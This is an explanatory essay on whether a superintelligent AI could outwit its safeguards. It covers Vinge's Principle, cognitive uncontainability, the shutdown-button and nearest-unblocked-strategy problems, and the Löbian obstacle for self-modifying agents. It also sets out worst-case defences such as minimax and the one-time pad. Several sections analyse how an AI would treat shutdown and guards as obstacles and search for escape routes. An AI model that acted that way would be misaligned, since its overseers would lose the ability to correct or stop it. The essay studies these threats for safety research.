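The reconstruction also has a gap between steps 1 and 4. Vinge's Principle implies that an amateur cannot predict which move Kasparov will choose, but the amateur can still list every legal move. Guards who could list and block all of the AI's options would not need to know which one it preferred, just as a bank can lock all its doors without guessing which one a burglar will try. The argument therefore needs the further claim that the guards cannot list all the options. This claim is called cognitive uncontainability, and whether it holds depends on the setting as well as on the AI.

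### Why indifference is enough

Yudkowsky's dismissal of resentment might seem to make safeguards unnecessary, since it isn't obvious why an AI with no urge to rebel would test them.

MIRI's 2025 introduction to the subject, *The Problem*, answers with the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. Anyone who tries to switch the AI off or give it a different goal is also an obstacle, because the ball would then be less likely to reach the top. The AI doesn't need to hate these people to treat them as obstacles, just as the chess program Stockfish doesn't hate the pieces it takes and builders don't hate the crabgrass they clear from a site.

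An AI does not need a separate desire to defeat its safeguards, since a good enough search for ways to reach almost any goal will also find ways to remove whatever blocks it. Arbital sums this up as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and shows how hard it is to make an exception. Suppose designers want an AI to accept a shutdown button, so they add a clause to its goals that makes it value the button's existence. The AI still has a reason to prefer that nobody presses the button. If they add another clause to deal with that, the reason to avoid shutdown tends to reappear somewhere else.

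This is consistent with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2001, when he rejected the idea of an AI with a human grievance but not the idea of a conflict. However, it requires an AI that pursues some result persistently enough to treat interference as a problem to solve. MIRI argues that developers will build such AIs because persistence makes an AI useful on long, difficult tasks.

### Other assumptions behind the inference

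Even an AI with conflicting goals will not get past its guards unless it operates in a rich domain. Designers who hope to deny it one by confining it to a game as simple as tic-tac-toe would also have to show that it has no options outside the game. Arbital points out that every game and every computer is embedded in the real world, which is far more complicated.

Whether they could show this is an open question even among the argument's supporters. LessWrong's *Strong uncontainability* asks whether tight limits on a computer's inputs and outputs could leave an AI with a set of options "too small and flat" to contain anything interesting. It also asks how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, that they had contained an AI with no rich way of communicating with people, and suggests 20% and 80% as possible answers without choosing between them.

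MIRI accepts that one could keep a superintelligence harmless by burying it deep underground without a network connection or any human contact. But it would then be useless, and people are building AI to affect the world. This resembles Vinge's objection to strict rules. The designers can make the domain less rich, but each restriction leaves the machine less able to do what they built it for, and a less careful competitor may not accept that loss.

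The argument also depends on a rich domain containing many routes that would work. MIRI says real life offers so many options that people could anticipate a hundred novel lines of attack and "still not have scratched the surface". It doesn't estimate how many would succeed, and having many options doesn't guarantee having many good ones. An amateur playing Kasparov has plenty of legal moves in most positions, but perhaps none that saves the game. Different lines of attack may also share requirements, such as money or computing power, which the guards could watch without having imagined the attacks.

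Finally, the argument depends on one open route being enough. MIRI expects a superintelligence to prepare many approaches and even attempt them at the same time, and notes that only one needs to work. This is true only if failed attempts don't expose the AI before a successful one takes effect. If the guards notice the first failure and shut the machine down, an open route helps only an AI that can recognise it in advance. A superintelligence would presumably be good at this, but the assumption is about its knowledge of its guards as well as its general ability.

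### Two hundred routes

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI could get past its safeguards by 200 routes, and the designers have a 99% chance of blocking each one, independently of the others. The chance that they block all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%. That leaves about an 87% chance that at least one route is open, even though each barrier looks very reliable by itself.

| Number of routes | Chance that all are blocked, at 0.99 each | Chance that all are blocked, at 0.999 each |
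|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

To be 90% sure of blocking all 200 routes, the designers would need barriers that fail only about once in 1,900 times.

These results depend heavily on the barriers failing independently. Even if each barrier has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all 200 hold would be 99% if they always all held or all failed together, and zero if exactly two always failed.

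A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the designers understand their machine well enough for every barrier to hold. In the remaining 10%, they have misunderstood something, and each barrier independently has only a 0.9 chance of holding. Any particular route is still blocked with a probability of 0.99, but the chance that all 200 are blocked rises from 0.13 to 0.90. In this example, the result depends mostly on whether the designers' understanding is sound, and the number of routes hardly matters.

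A single measure can also block many strategies. If a machine really has no network connection, it can't use any strategy that needs one, including strategies that nobody has imagined. The Alignment Forum's version of *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the extreme case, in which an AI has a concept that covers everything people would consider low-value. One instruction to avoid such things would then rule out every bad strategy. According to the article, a few patches or a set of labelled examples probably couldn't teach an AI this concept, because human values are so complicated.

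Layers of safeguards can also help a great deal. If each of the 200 routes had three barriers, one behind another, and each barrier failed independently one time in a hundred, a route would be open only one time in a million. The chance of blocking all 200 would be 0.9998. The layers would help much less if a single trick could defeat all three barriers, and a capable opponent would be looking for such a trick.

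The greater weakness in the example is the assumption that the designers' list is complete. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* warns against telling an AI to pursue a goal by any method except the bad ones people have already excluded. When one option is forbidden, a search tends to find the next best one, which may be very similar. The designers can forbid that option too, but they still won't know how many others remain.

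Suppose the designers block all 200 listed routes perfectly but miss one, which has an even chance of being blocked by luck. Their chance of success is 0.5, and no further work on the 200 will improve it. This is a better argument for rejecting such plans than multiplying the barriers' probabilities of holding, because it doesn't require the barriers to fail independently. It does require that the missing route exists and that the AI finds it.

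### Safeguards that remain

Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal still included safeguards. A stray particle of radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and programmers make mistakes. Either could turn a Friendly AI into something its earlier self would have considered unfriendly. The AI therefore has its own reason to want protection against such errors, and Yudkowsky expected it to help build the safeguards.

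He distinguished the "professional paranoid", who takes real risks of malfunction seriously, from the "adversarial paranoid", who treats the AI as an enemy. The distinction matters in practice when an AI can rewrite its own code, because it might delete a safeguard that serves none of its goals. He therefore wanted features that the AI would put back if someone else deleted them.

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* leaves more room for safeguards that an AI would not endorse. It divides safety measures into three kinds. Directing an AI means giving it goals that lead it to do the right thing when it is free to act. Limiting it means keeping it from thinking or acting at all in areas where its goals are not yet trustworthy. Opposing it means trying to stop it from succeeding at something harmful that it would do if it could. The article rejects opposition as the main defence,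 but still supports having a big lever that cuts the electricity, provided that nobody relies on it.

Engineers put a nuclear reactor inside a concrete shell in case the core melts, but they don't plan a meltdown and rely on the shell to contain it. Designers who keep an AI off the Internet should likewise imagine that it will get access anyway, and ask whether they would still be safe. If it ever does try to escape, they should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed.

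A calculation shows why designers should keep a fallback but work as if they had none. Suppose they have a 0.8 chance of getting an AI's goals right, and a 0.13 chance that their barriers would hold if the goals were wrong. The barriers raise the overall chance of safety from 0.8 to about 0.83. But if the barriers make the designers feel secure, and their chance of getting the goals right slips to 0.77 as a result, the overall chance falls back to about 0.8.

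If barriers worked 90% of the time, the same slip would hardly matter, and putting most of the effort into opposition might be reasonable. Arbital's order of priorities therefore depends on its view that barriers would not hold well. Arbital also has no finished alternative, and calls how to build an AI that never searches for ways around its operators "a major open problem".

### Strategies nobody would recognise

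Some safety plans let an AI devise any strategy but require people to inspect each proposal before anyone acts on it. The argument doesn't seem to apply to these plans, because inspectors don't have to predict a strategy they have already been shown.

Yudkowsky described a difficulty for such plans in July 2015, in the Arbital article on cognitive uncontainability. He imagined people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They could understand a proposal to run cold river water over some surfaces. But if they saw only a sketch of an air conditioner, with no demonstration or explanation, they would not recognise it as a solution. The LessWrong article, which sets the example in the 10th century, says they would first have to learn how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. Arbital calls an agent "strongly" uncontainable when it can use facts like these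 that the people watching it don't know.

The air conditioner example goes well beyond Vinge's Principle. An amateur who fails to predict Kasparov's queen sacrifice can often understand it a few moves later, because both players know the rules of chess. The 11th-century householder can't tell what the air conditioner does even with the complete design. An inspector in the same position might approve something dangerous because it looked harmless. Refusing every proposal that people don't fully understand would require no foresight, but it would also have ruled out the air conditioner.

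How much the example proves depends on how much people have yet to discover about the world. Those who find it persuasive argue that people in the 20th century used methods that people in the 10th could not have recognised, despite having much the same brains, and that it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter. Well-understood subjects such as chemistry suggest that less remains to be discovered, and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations, is weak evidence for the same view. If undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, for instance, their absence would be even harder to explain.

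Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers written with Nate Soares, also of MIRI. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book, divides the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards a chosen result. Stockfish steers a chess game towards checkmate no matter "what clever moves the human comes up with". The supplement allows one exception. The human could turn Stockfish off, and Stockfish couldn't prevent it because the switch isn't on the chessboard. In *The Problem*, MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks his audience to think of the world as a larger chessboard. An AI that could play on that board would have to take the switch into account.

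The supplement also gives a reason to expect conflicting goals. Minds that predict well tend to agree with one another because they can correct their predictions by observing what happens. Observation doesn't correct goals in the same way, and equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides of a war. Developers can therefore expect more computing power and data to improve an AI's predictions, but not to bring its goals closer to their own.

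The practical advice has changed more than the argument. In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted designers to stop thinking about how to control an AI and build a Friendly one instead. By 2025 MIRI believed nobody was close to knowing how to give a superintelligence the right goals, and it called for a worldwide halt to attempts to build one.

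## Whether the premise also rules out building a friendly superintelligence

Yudkowsky used Vinge's Principle against people who hoped to outguess a hostile superintelligence, but a critic can also use it against Friendly AI. The critic can argue that if the makers of a superintelligence can't predict what it will do, they can't know in advance that it will be friendly. If so, the argument proves too much, because it rules out every way of living with a superintelligence, including the one Yudkowsky recommended.

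The critic's objection is stronger than MIRI's later view that nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence the right goals, because it implies that nobody could ever know they had succeeded.

### What Yampolskiy proved

Yampolskiy offers the most formal support for the charge. His proof applies the imitation argument to a superintelligence. A person who could accurately predict its decisions would be as smart as it is, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. He concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility".

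The proof doesn't show that building a friendly superintelligence is impossible. It shows that nobody could predict every decision a superintelligence makes, but it doesn't establish how many decisions people would get wrong or whether any of those would be harmful. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he allows that statistical predictions can still beat chance. He also thinks that people can make AI safer, because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

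Programmers can be certain that a system is safe without predicting each of its actions. For example, a correctly written chess program that only picks from a list of legal moves will never move a rook diagonally. Its programmers can be sure of this without knowing which moves it will make, because every move it can pick is legal. Friendliness is far harder to define than how a rook moves, but the proof doesn't rule out the same kind of certainty about it.

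Yampolskiy has a better reason for pessimism, which is that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and he thinks the great majority are unsafe, mostly because of their side effects. A spectator who wants Kasparov to win doesn't mind which moves he plays, but a passenger who wants to get to the airport also wants the driver not to run anybody over. If an AI's goal specified only the outcome, its makers could choose the right outcome and still be horrified by how the AI achieved it. They would have to include in the goal everything people care about along the way, which makes it much harder to write.

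He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. The chess figures support this only weakly, because an advantage of 800 rating points would have improved players' guesses about Stockfish's moves by only about five percentage points. People would probably do worse at guessing a superintelligence's actions, because it would have more options than the few dozen moves available at a time in chess. But the figures aren't evidence that predictions become worthless as the gap widens.

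### Whether intelligence and predictability are opposed

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the more ambitious argument that there is a trade-off between a system's intelligence and its predictability. A more intelligent system uses better methods to make predictions than a less intelligent one, so the less intelligent one will struggle to predict it. They suggest that if the less intelligent system could easily predict the other, the other was not so intelligent after all.

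Greater skill makes behaviour more predictable, not less, wherever the observer can work out the right answer. If a good mathematician and a careless schoolchild both multiply 17 by 24, the mathematician's answer is much easier to predict, because it will be 408. This is why Vinge's Principle applies only to rich domains.

Their main argument is about deliberation, meaning the process of making up one's mind by weighing reasons. It goes roughly like this:

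1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty the result of its own deliberation without going through it.
2. Any method for predicting whether a superintelligence will do harm would have to be simpler than the superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence could use any such simple method on itself, and would then know the result of its deliberation in advance.
4. So no such method can exist.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that deliberation may be deterministic. An outsider who knew enough about a person's brain might predict whether that person would choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner. The person couldn't save time by using the same method, because working through all their own brain states would take much longer than deciding.

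But someone who hasn't decided what to have for dinner can still be sure they won't choose rat poison. Predicting that a decision will fall within an acceptable range requires knowing much less than predicting the decision itself. A superintelligence that used some method to learn only that its decision would be harmless would still have almost everything left to decide.

The argument is stronger against an AI that can reason its way to new goals. If someone might talk a diner out of wanting to live, the diner can't be as sure of refusing the poison. The makers of such an AI would have to understand both its initial goals and how those goals could change.

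The essay also considers the reply that knowing an AI's goal is enough for safety. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that safety doesn't require predicting every output, and they grant that a known goal, hard-wired by engineers, would solve the problem. But they don't expect advanced AI to have such a goal. Their doubt is about how people will build AI, and it is compatible with the view that a smarter mind could be predictable in the way safety requires.

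### What Deep Blue's programmers knew

In 2008 Yudkowsky used Deep Blue, which had a hard-wired goal, to explain how people can build something smarter than themselves. They can't predict its exact answers, but they may be able to predict that the answers will be good by a standard they know. His colleague Marcello Herreshoff stated a similar idea as a rule that people run a computer program only when they know an important fact about its output but not the output itself.

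Take a program that searches for two factors of a very large number and multiplies them together as a check before printing them. Its user has no idea which digits will appear, but knows that the two numbers will give the original when multiplied. (Herreshoff's rule has exceptions, since people also write programs for chores such as printing the numbers from 1 to 100. Nobody needs a superintelligence for those.)

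Deep Blue's programmers knew how it chose its moves. It searched several moves ahead through its own moves and the opponent's replies, scored the positions at the end of each line, and chose the move that led to the best score it could get against good replies. A programmer could check that better positions for Deep Blue received higher scores and that the program aimed for high scores instead of low ones. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, described the result as a well-justified but abstract belief that Deep Blue was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end.

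The same article gives an example relevant to the deliberation argument. A chess program that could examine its own workings might have to decide whether to think for another minute. It can't predict what it will think, or it wouldn't need the minute. But it can still expect the extra thought to help, because it knows it will be looking for a winning move.

Yudkowsky thought that programmers usually learn only a small part of what they know about a program like Deep Blue by testing it. If engineers test four promising designs and keep the best one, the test gives them at most two bits of information, enough to pick one option out of four. They needed far more information to find those four among all possible programs, most of which can't play chess at all.

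One reader objected that the engineers' thinking also depends on tests. A car designer relies on other people's measurements of properties such as air resistance and the strength of materials. This objection seems right, and it is a serious difficulty for Friendly AI. The first people to design a superintelligence would have no measurements from earlier ones, and if a test failed, they might not get to run another.

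### Trying and succeeding

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) were more exact about how much an AI's makers could know. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), they wrote that nobody can guarantee how an agent's dealings with the world will turn out, but it may be possible to guarantee what the agent is trying to do, given what it knows. Inspecting Deep Blue might show that it searches for winning positions, but could not show that it would beat Kasparov.

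This is in tension with the confident forecast that a superintelligence would defeat its guards. Two chess programs might score positions in the same way, but one looks ten moves ahead and the other only one. Both are trying to win, yet a strong amateur would beat the second. Predicting that a program will succeed therefore requires evidence of its strength as well as knowledge of its goal.

The claim that an AI will be friendly and the claim that a hostile AI will win don't contradict each other, because they need different evidence. To say that an AI will be friendly, someone has to know its goal, whereas to say that a hostile AI will win, they have to know that it is much more capable than its opponents, and little about its goal except that it conflicts with theirs. But what a designer might learn by reading the code can't make the forecast of victory more certain.

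The makers of a Friendly AI usually don't need a guarantee that it will succeed. If one way of curing a disease fails, the AI can learn from the failure and try another. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought changes to the AI's own program would be the exception, because it might need to make a million of them in a row without a catastrophic mistake. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of making all of them safely would be about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the AI would have to cut the risk to about one in 100 million per change.

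They hoped that mathematical proof could provide such reliability, since a computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic and therefore much easier to reason about than the outside world. They also expected an AI with good goals to want to keep them. Gandhi didn't want to kill people, so he would have refused a pill he knew would make him want to. Such an AI would likewise refuse changes it knew would corrupt its goals, but it would have to predict the effects of each change correctly.

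### Approving a successor

Vinge's Principle also applies to an AI that improves itself, because it can't predict exactly what a smarter version will do. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) thought it likely that people would build an AI that then created a superintelligence, instead of building the superintelligence directly. The outcome would then depend on how well the first AI could judge a successor smarter than itself. They contrasted checking that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement with checking an artificial general that must run an entire war and can devise its own strategies.

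The first AI, or parent, has to reason about a smarter successor without predicting its actions, which Soares and Fallenstein call Vingean reflection. Under Vinge's Principle, the parent can't work out what the successor would do in every situation, so it can't approve the successor by checking that all those actions are good.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models the problem formally. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very like itself, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The agent reasons in a formal theory *T*, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. It has a goal *G*, and it takes an action *b* only after proving in *T* that if it takes *b*, then *G* will be met.

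For example, suppose that a parent AI runs a dam and its goal is for the reservoir never to overflow. It is considering a successor with a much better understanding of the weather. The parent can't predict how the successor will set the gates, so instead of checking the settings one at a time, it tries to prove a single statement that covers them all:

*For every action b, if the successor takes b, then G is met.*

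The proof covers particular actions only through statements that hold "for every" action. Arbital says Vinge's Principle takes this form in the theory of tiling agents. The proof therefore works even if the parent knows no more about the next gate setting than an amateur knows about Kasparov's next move.

The natural proof has three steps:

1. The successor's code shows that it takes an action *b* only if it has proved in *T* that taking *b* will meet the goal.
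2. Whatever anyone proves in *T* is true.
3. So, for every *b*, if the successor takes *b*, the goal is met.

A human engineer who trusts *T* would accept this immediately, but the parent can't, because it also reasons in *T* and can't prove in *T* that everything provable in *T* is true.

### Löb's theorem

The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal theory *T* strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb showed that if *T* can prove the statement "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true", then *T* can also prove *φ* itself. In the words of *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

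The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct a sentence *S* that is equivalent, within *T*, to "if *T* proves *S*, then *φ*". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that *T* proves *S*. A computer can check a proof mechanically, and *T* is strong enough to describe the check, so *T* also proves that it proves *S*.
2. But *S* is equivalent to "if *T* proves *S*, then *φ*". Putting these together, *T* proves *φ*.
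3. So if *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves *φ*. By the assumption that *T* trusts itself about *φ*, it follows that if *T* proves *S*, then *φ* is true.
4. That conclusion is equivalent to *S*, and every step leading to it can be carried out in *T*. So *T* proves *S*, and therefore *φ*.

Now let *φ* be "0 = 1". If a theory could prove that everything it proves is true, that would include *φ*, and the theory could therefore prove *φ*. It would be inconsistent, and since anything follows from a contradiction, an agent using it could prove that any action would meet its goal. A consistent theory therefore can't prove in general that its own proofs are sound, and the parent in charge of the dam can't approve a successor that reasons the same way it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

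The problem affects more than one unusual design. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a safe default, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that suggests better actions. Each suggestion must come with a proof that it is at least as good as the default, and if a simple checker finds a fault in the proof, the agent falls back on the default. People who trust the theory behind the proofs can trust this agent without predicting its suggestions. But the agent can't use the same argument to approve a successor with the same design.

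Fallenstein and Soares found the same difficulty in the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues had listed Gödel machines among the toy systems that research on Friendly AI could build on. Fallenstein and Soares showed that a Gödel machine can't prove that another one using the same theory is consistent. It also has trouble proving that a change would be better than staying as it is, because it can't rule out that its present theory is inconsistent, in which case it might by luck "prove" that it should switch to the best possible policy.

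### The agent that never presses the button

Fallenstein and Soares showed that trying to get around Löb's theorem by simply designing agents to trust their successors can go wrong. Their example is an agent whose only goal is to press a certain button at some time, no matter when.

The agent considers waiting, which would leave it in the same position at the next step. It would then either press the button or find a good argument that waiting longer will still lead to a press. Since it trusts its future reasoning, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. This is called the procrastination paradox.

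An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't make this argument, because it can't prove that its future proofs will be sound. So it presses the button. The same limitation prevents it from approving a good successor, and any solution has to let it approve one without also letting it use this argument to avoid pressing the button.

### Trusting a weaker theory

The simplest way around the obstacle is for each successor to use a weaker theory than its parent. Suppose *T*₀ is ZFC, *T*₁ is ZFC plus the assumption that whatever ZFC proves is true, *T*₂ is *T*₁ plus the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in *T*₇ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₆, because *T*₇ includes the assumption that whatever *T*₆ proves is true. That successor can approve one that reasons in *T*₅.

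After seven rewrites, the agent is using ZFC and can't approve any more successors by this argument. Starting with *T*₁₀₀₀ would only delay this. Each generation also has to use a weaker theory than its parent did, which is the opposite of what we'd want from an AI that is supposed to be improving.

Fallenstein found a way to avoid running out, using an infinite sequence of sound theories. Each theory can prove that the next is right, but only about statements that something is true at every moment, where a computer could check any given moment. "The AI never destroys the world" can take this form. An agent can't use this limited trust to justify procrastinating, because "the agent will press the button eventually" doesn't fit the form. Fallenstein and Soares adapted the result to an agent that values earlier rewards more than later ones, but still considered a fully satisfying solution an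 open problem.

The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested a different compromise in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). It is easier to justify letting a successor think than letting it act. If the successor only looks for proofs and the original agent decides what to do with them, the problem becomes one that Weaver's logic can already handle. For an AI modifying itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

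Bill Hibbard doubted that proofs would provide the promised reliability anyway. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he argued that an agent can prove things about the outside world only by assuming probabilities for what it might observe. If those assumptions are arbitrary, the proof is no more reliable than an ordinary statistical calculation. This is a good objection to a proof that the dam's reservoir won't overflow, which depends on the weather, but it is weaker against proofs about a successor's code. Fallenstein and Soares also thought formal logic was a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but a natural one for reasoning about programs.

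### Trust without proof

Because people trust their own reasoning without proving it sound, researchers have tried to replace the parent's proofs with probabilities. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. The probabilities act as prices in a market where traders bet on the statements. The reasoner sets these prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses.

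Such a reasoner can learn facts about a computation that is too long for it to run. Suppose a series of statements is divided into groups of seven, and exactly three statements in each group are true, but it is hard to tell which. The reasoner will learn to give the statements in each group probabilities that add up to about three, even while it remains unsure about every one of them. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers knew something about its moves as a whole, although they did not know what any particular move would be.

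It also learns to trust its own future beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account by the same group, expresses the idea as

Pr_now(*φ* | Pr_later(*φ*) > *p*) ≳ *p*

If the reasoner learns that it will later give *φ* a probability above *p*, it should now give *φ* a probability of at least about *p*. This can't hold exactly, because of self-referential statements such as "I will later give this statement a probability below *p*". If the reasoner learned that its later probability would be above *p*, it would know the statement was false. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the paradox by letting the reasoner see its future probabilities only approximately.

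The result has two large gaps. It concerns beliefs, so it doesn't tell an agent how to choose actions or whether a successor will keep its goals. It also mostly describes the long run. Someone could completely ruin the reasoner's beliefs on its 23rd day and it would still satisfy the definition, but an AI about to approve its successor needs to be right when it makes that decision.

Using probabilities does not solve the problem by itself. Fallenstein and Soares mention an earlier system that used them to get around Löb's theorem but fell into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that the obstacle also arises in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and philosophy. It proposed two new logics that avoid the obstacle.

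In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) proved tiling results for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome. Ordinary versions of this rule don't tile. For example, an agent might want to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, but if the attack came, retaliating would only make things worse for the agent, so it wouldn't. It would therefore prefer to rewrite itself in advance as an agent that does retaliate. Demski and colleagues instead used updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

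Even this agent can have reason to change itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that it presses green on the other occasion, pressing red has the higher expected payoff, so it can end up with $5 when it could have had $10. The agent would gain by rewriting itself to coordinate its choices.

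Demski and colleagues had to assume that there were no such traps. They then proved that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is consistent with Vinge's Principle because the agent knows only the rule by which it will choose its future actions. But each modification can change only one response to one situation. The agent also has to know how valuable its best future action will be without knowing which action it is. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it, and admit that it almost violates Vinge's Principle. The research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* try to weaken this assumption by letting the agent make errors that disappear over time.

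Demski and colleagues also apply the idea of trust to people judging an AI. They ask whether people who built an AI according to some proposal would later have reason to wish they had built it differently. The critic of Friendly AI was asking nearly the same question, but they say they are still far from being able to draw much practical advice about it from their theorems.

### Trained networks

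Most of this work describes agents whose designers wrote their decision rules. Today's leading AI systems are instead neural networks, which learn their behaviour as training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Fallenstein and Soares's paper *Vingean Reflection*, conceded that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defended proofs as the best model then available of abstract reasoning about a smarter agent.

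The theory applies most directly where a network only makes suggestions and a conventional program checks them, as in Fallenstein and Soares's design. The program can check a proof regardless of how the network found it. A software project called *climber* uses this arrangement to extend a formal theory. In the full version, a language model proposes new axioms, each with a certificate of soundness, and a proof checker accepts or rejects them. The formal theory can grow stronger without having to prove its own soundness, because the certificates rely on a separate, stronger theory. By Gödel's results on consistency, though, it can never become as strong as that theory.

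The parent AI at the dam began its proof by reading its successor's code and finding a rule that governed every movement of the gates. Developers can't take this first step with a trained network that acts directly, because they can read all its weights but won't find such a rule written there. This difficulty is unrelated to Löb's theorem and would remain if the network were no smarter than its developers.

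## Safety plans that cover every strategy without predicting any

An AI reasoning about its successor can try to prove one statement that covers everything the successor might do. People defending themselves against a hostile AI can sometimes do the same. Step 4 is not a reason to reject a defence that works against every possible strategy.

### Preparing for the worst case

Game theorists describe such a defender as looking for

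max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is the defender's plan, *y* is the opponent's reply, and *u*(*x*, *y*) is how good the outcome is for the defender. For each plan, the defender finds the worst result that any reply could produce, then picks the plan whose worst result is best. If that plan is *x*\* and its worst result is *v*, then *u*(*x*\*, *y*) ≥ *v* for every *y*. This bound doesn't depend on the opponent's intelligence. A brilliant opponent may find the reply that holds the defender to *v*, but no reply can produce a worse result.

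Suppose one lock scores 9 out of 10 against a burglar with picks and 0 against a burglar with a copied key, while another lock scores 6 and 5. A shopkeeper who was sure nobody had copied the key would buy the first lock. The second lock has the better worst case, because it scores at least 5 even if the burglar knows which lock is on the door.

This kind of caution can require large sacrifices. The shopkeeper gives up three points against burglars with picks, and sometimes the plan with the best worst case is to do nothing. For example, never building a superintelligence rules out every strategy it could have used, though not the strategies of other developers.

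A defender can choose at random when an opponent could beat any fixed choice by foreseeing it. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who rolls a die to pick each throw will on average win a third of the rounds, lose a third and draw a third. These odds hold even against a superintelligence, unless it can predict the roll.

### Tic-tac-toe in one rule

A player who moves first at tic-tac-toe can guarantee at least a draw without looking ahead. Suppose the squares are numbered 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom. The player takes the centre, square 5, and pairs the other eight squares as 1 with 2, 3 with 6, 9 with 8, and 7 with 4. Whenever the opponent takes a square, the player takes its partner.

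The opponent can never complete a line. Four of the eight lines run through the centre, which is already gone. The other four are the sides of the board, and each side contains both squares of one pair, so the opponent never gets all of it. This proves that the player can't lose, and it does so without listing any of the opponent's strategies. (A perfect player who moves second can't lose either, but needs more complicated rules.)

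Chess also has a guarantee of this kind. Because the game is finite and both players see everything, either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw. But nobody knows which is true, or what the unbeatable strategy is. So in a rich domain, there may well be a guarantee that the weaker party can't find.

### The one-time pad

A one-time pad encrypts a message with a random key of the same length. If we number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, we can encrypt YES with the key QBK by adding the numbers letter by letter, starting again from 0 after 25. The result is OFC, and anyone who has the key can subtract it to recover YES.

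An eavesdropper who sees OFC and tries all 17,576 three-letter keys will get every three-letter string exactly once. The key QBK gives YES, for example, and the key XLP gives RUN, so seeing OFC doesn't help the eavesdropper work out which string was sent.

Exactly one key turns a given message *m* into a given ciphertext *c*. If the message has *n* letters and all keys are equally likely, the chance of seeing *c* is 1/26^*n* whatever *m* was. By Bayes' rule, P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*), so seeing the ciphertext should change the eavesdropper's beliefs only about the message's length. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, proved this in the 1940s. The result holds even for an eavesdropper with unlimited intelligence and computing power.

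The proof requires the key to be random, secret and used only once. If the sender uses a key twice, the eavesdropper can subtract one ciphertext from the other. The key cancels out and leaves the difference between the two messages, which is often enough to recover both. During the Second World War, Soviet suppliers issued some pages of key twice, and American codebreakers eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages.

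The guarantee also covers only secrecy. An eavesdropper who correctly guesses that OFC means YES can replace it with HVX, which the recipient will decrypt as RUN.

### Missing information and physical limits

More generally, no amount of thinking can extract a fact from data that don't depend on it. Suppose engineers use a physical random process to choose a 20-digit code for a lock, and nothing the AI has observed depends on the code. Each guess has a 1 in 10^20 chance of being right. If the lock jams after ten wrong guesses, the AI has a 1 in 10^19 chance of opening it by guessing, however clever it is.

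Physics sets other limits. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to travel from the Moon, so an AI on Earth can't react to an event there any sooner. Ordinary computing also requires a minimum amount of energy, because erasing a bit of information always releases a little heat. At the temperature of deep space, erasing one bit for each of the 2^256 keys of a modern cipher would take more energy than converting ten million Suns entirely into energy would release.

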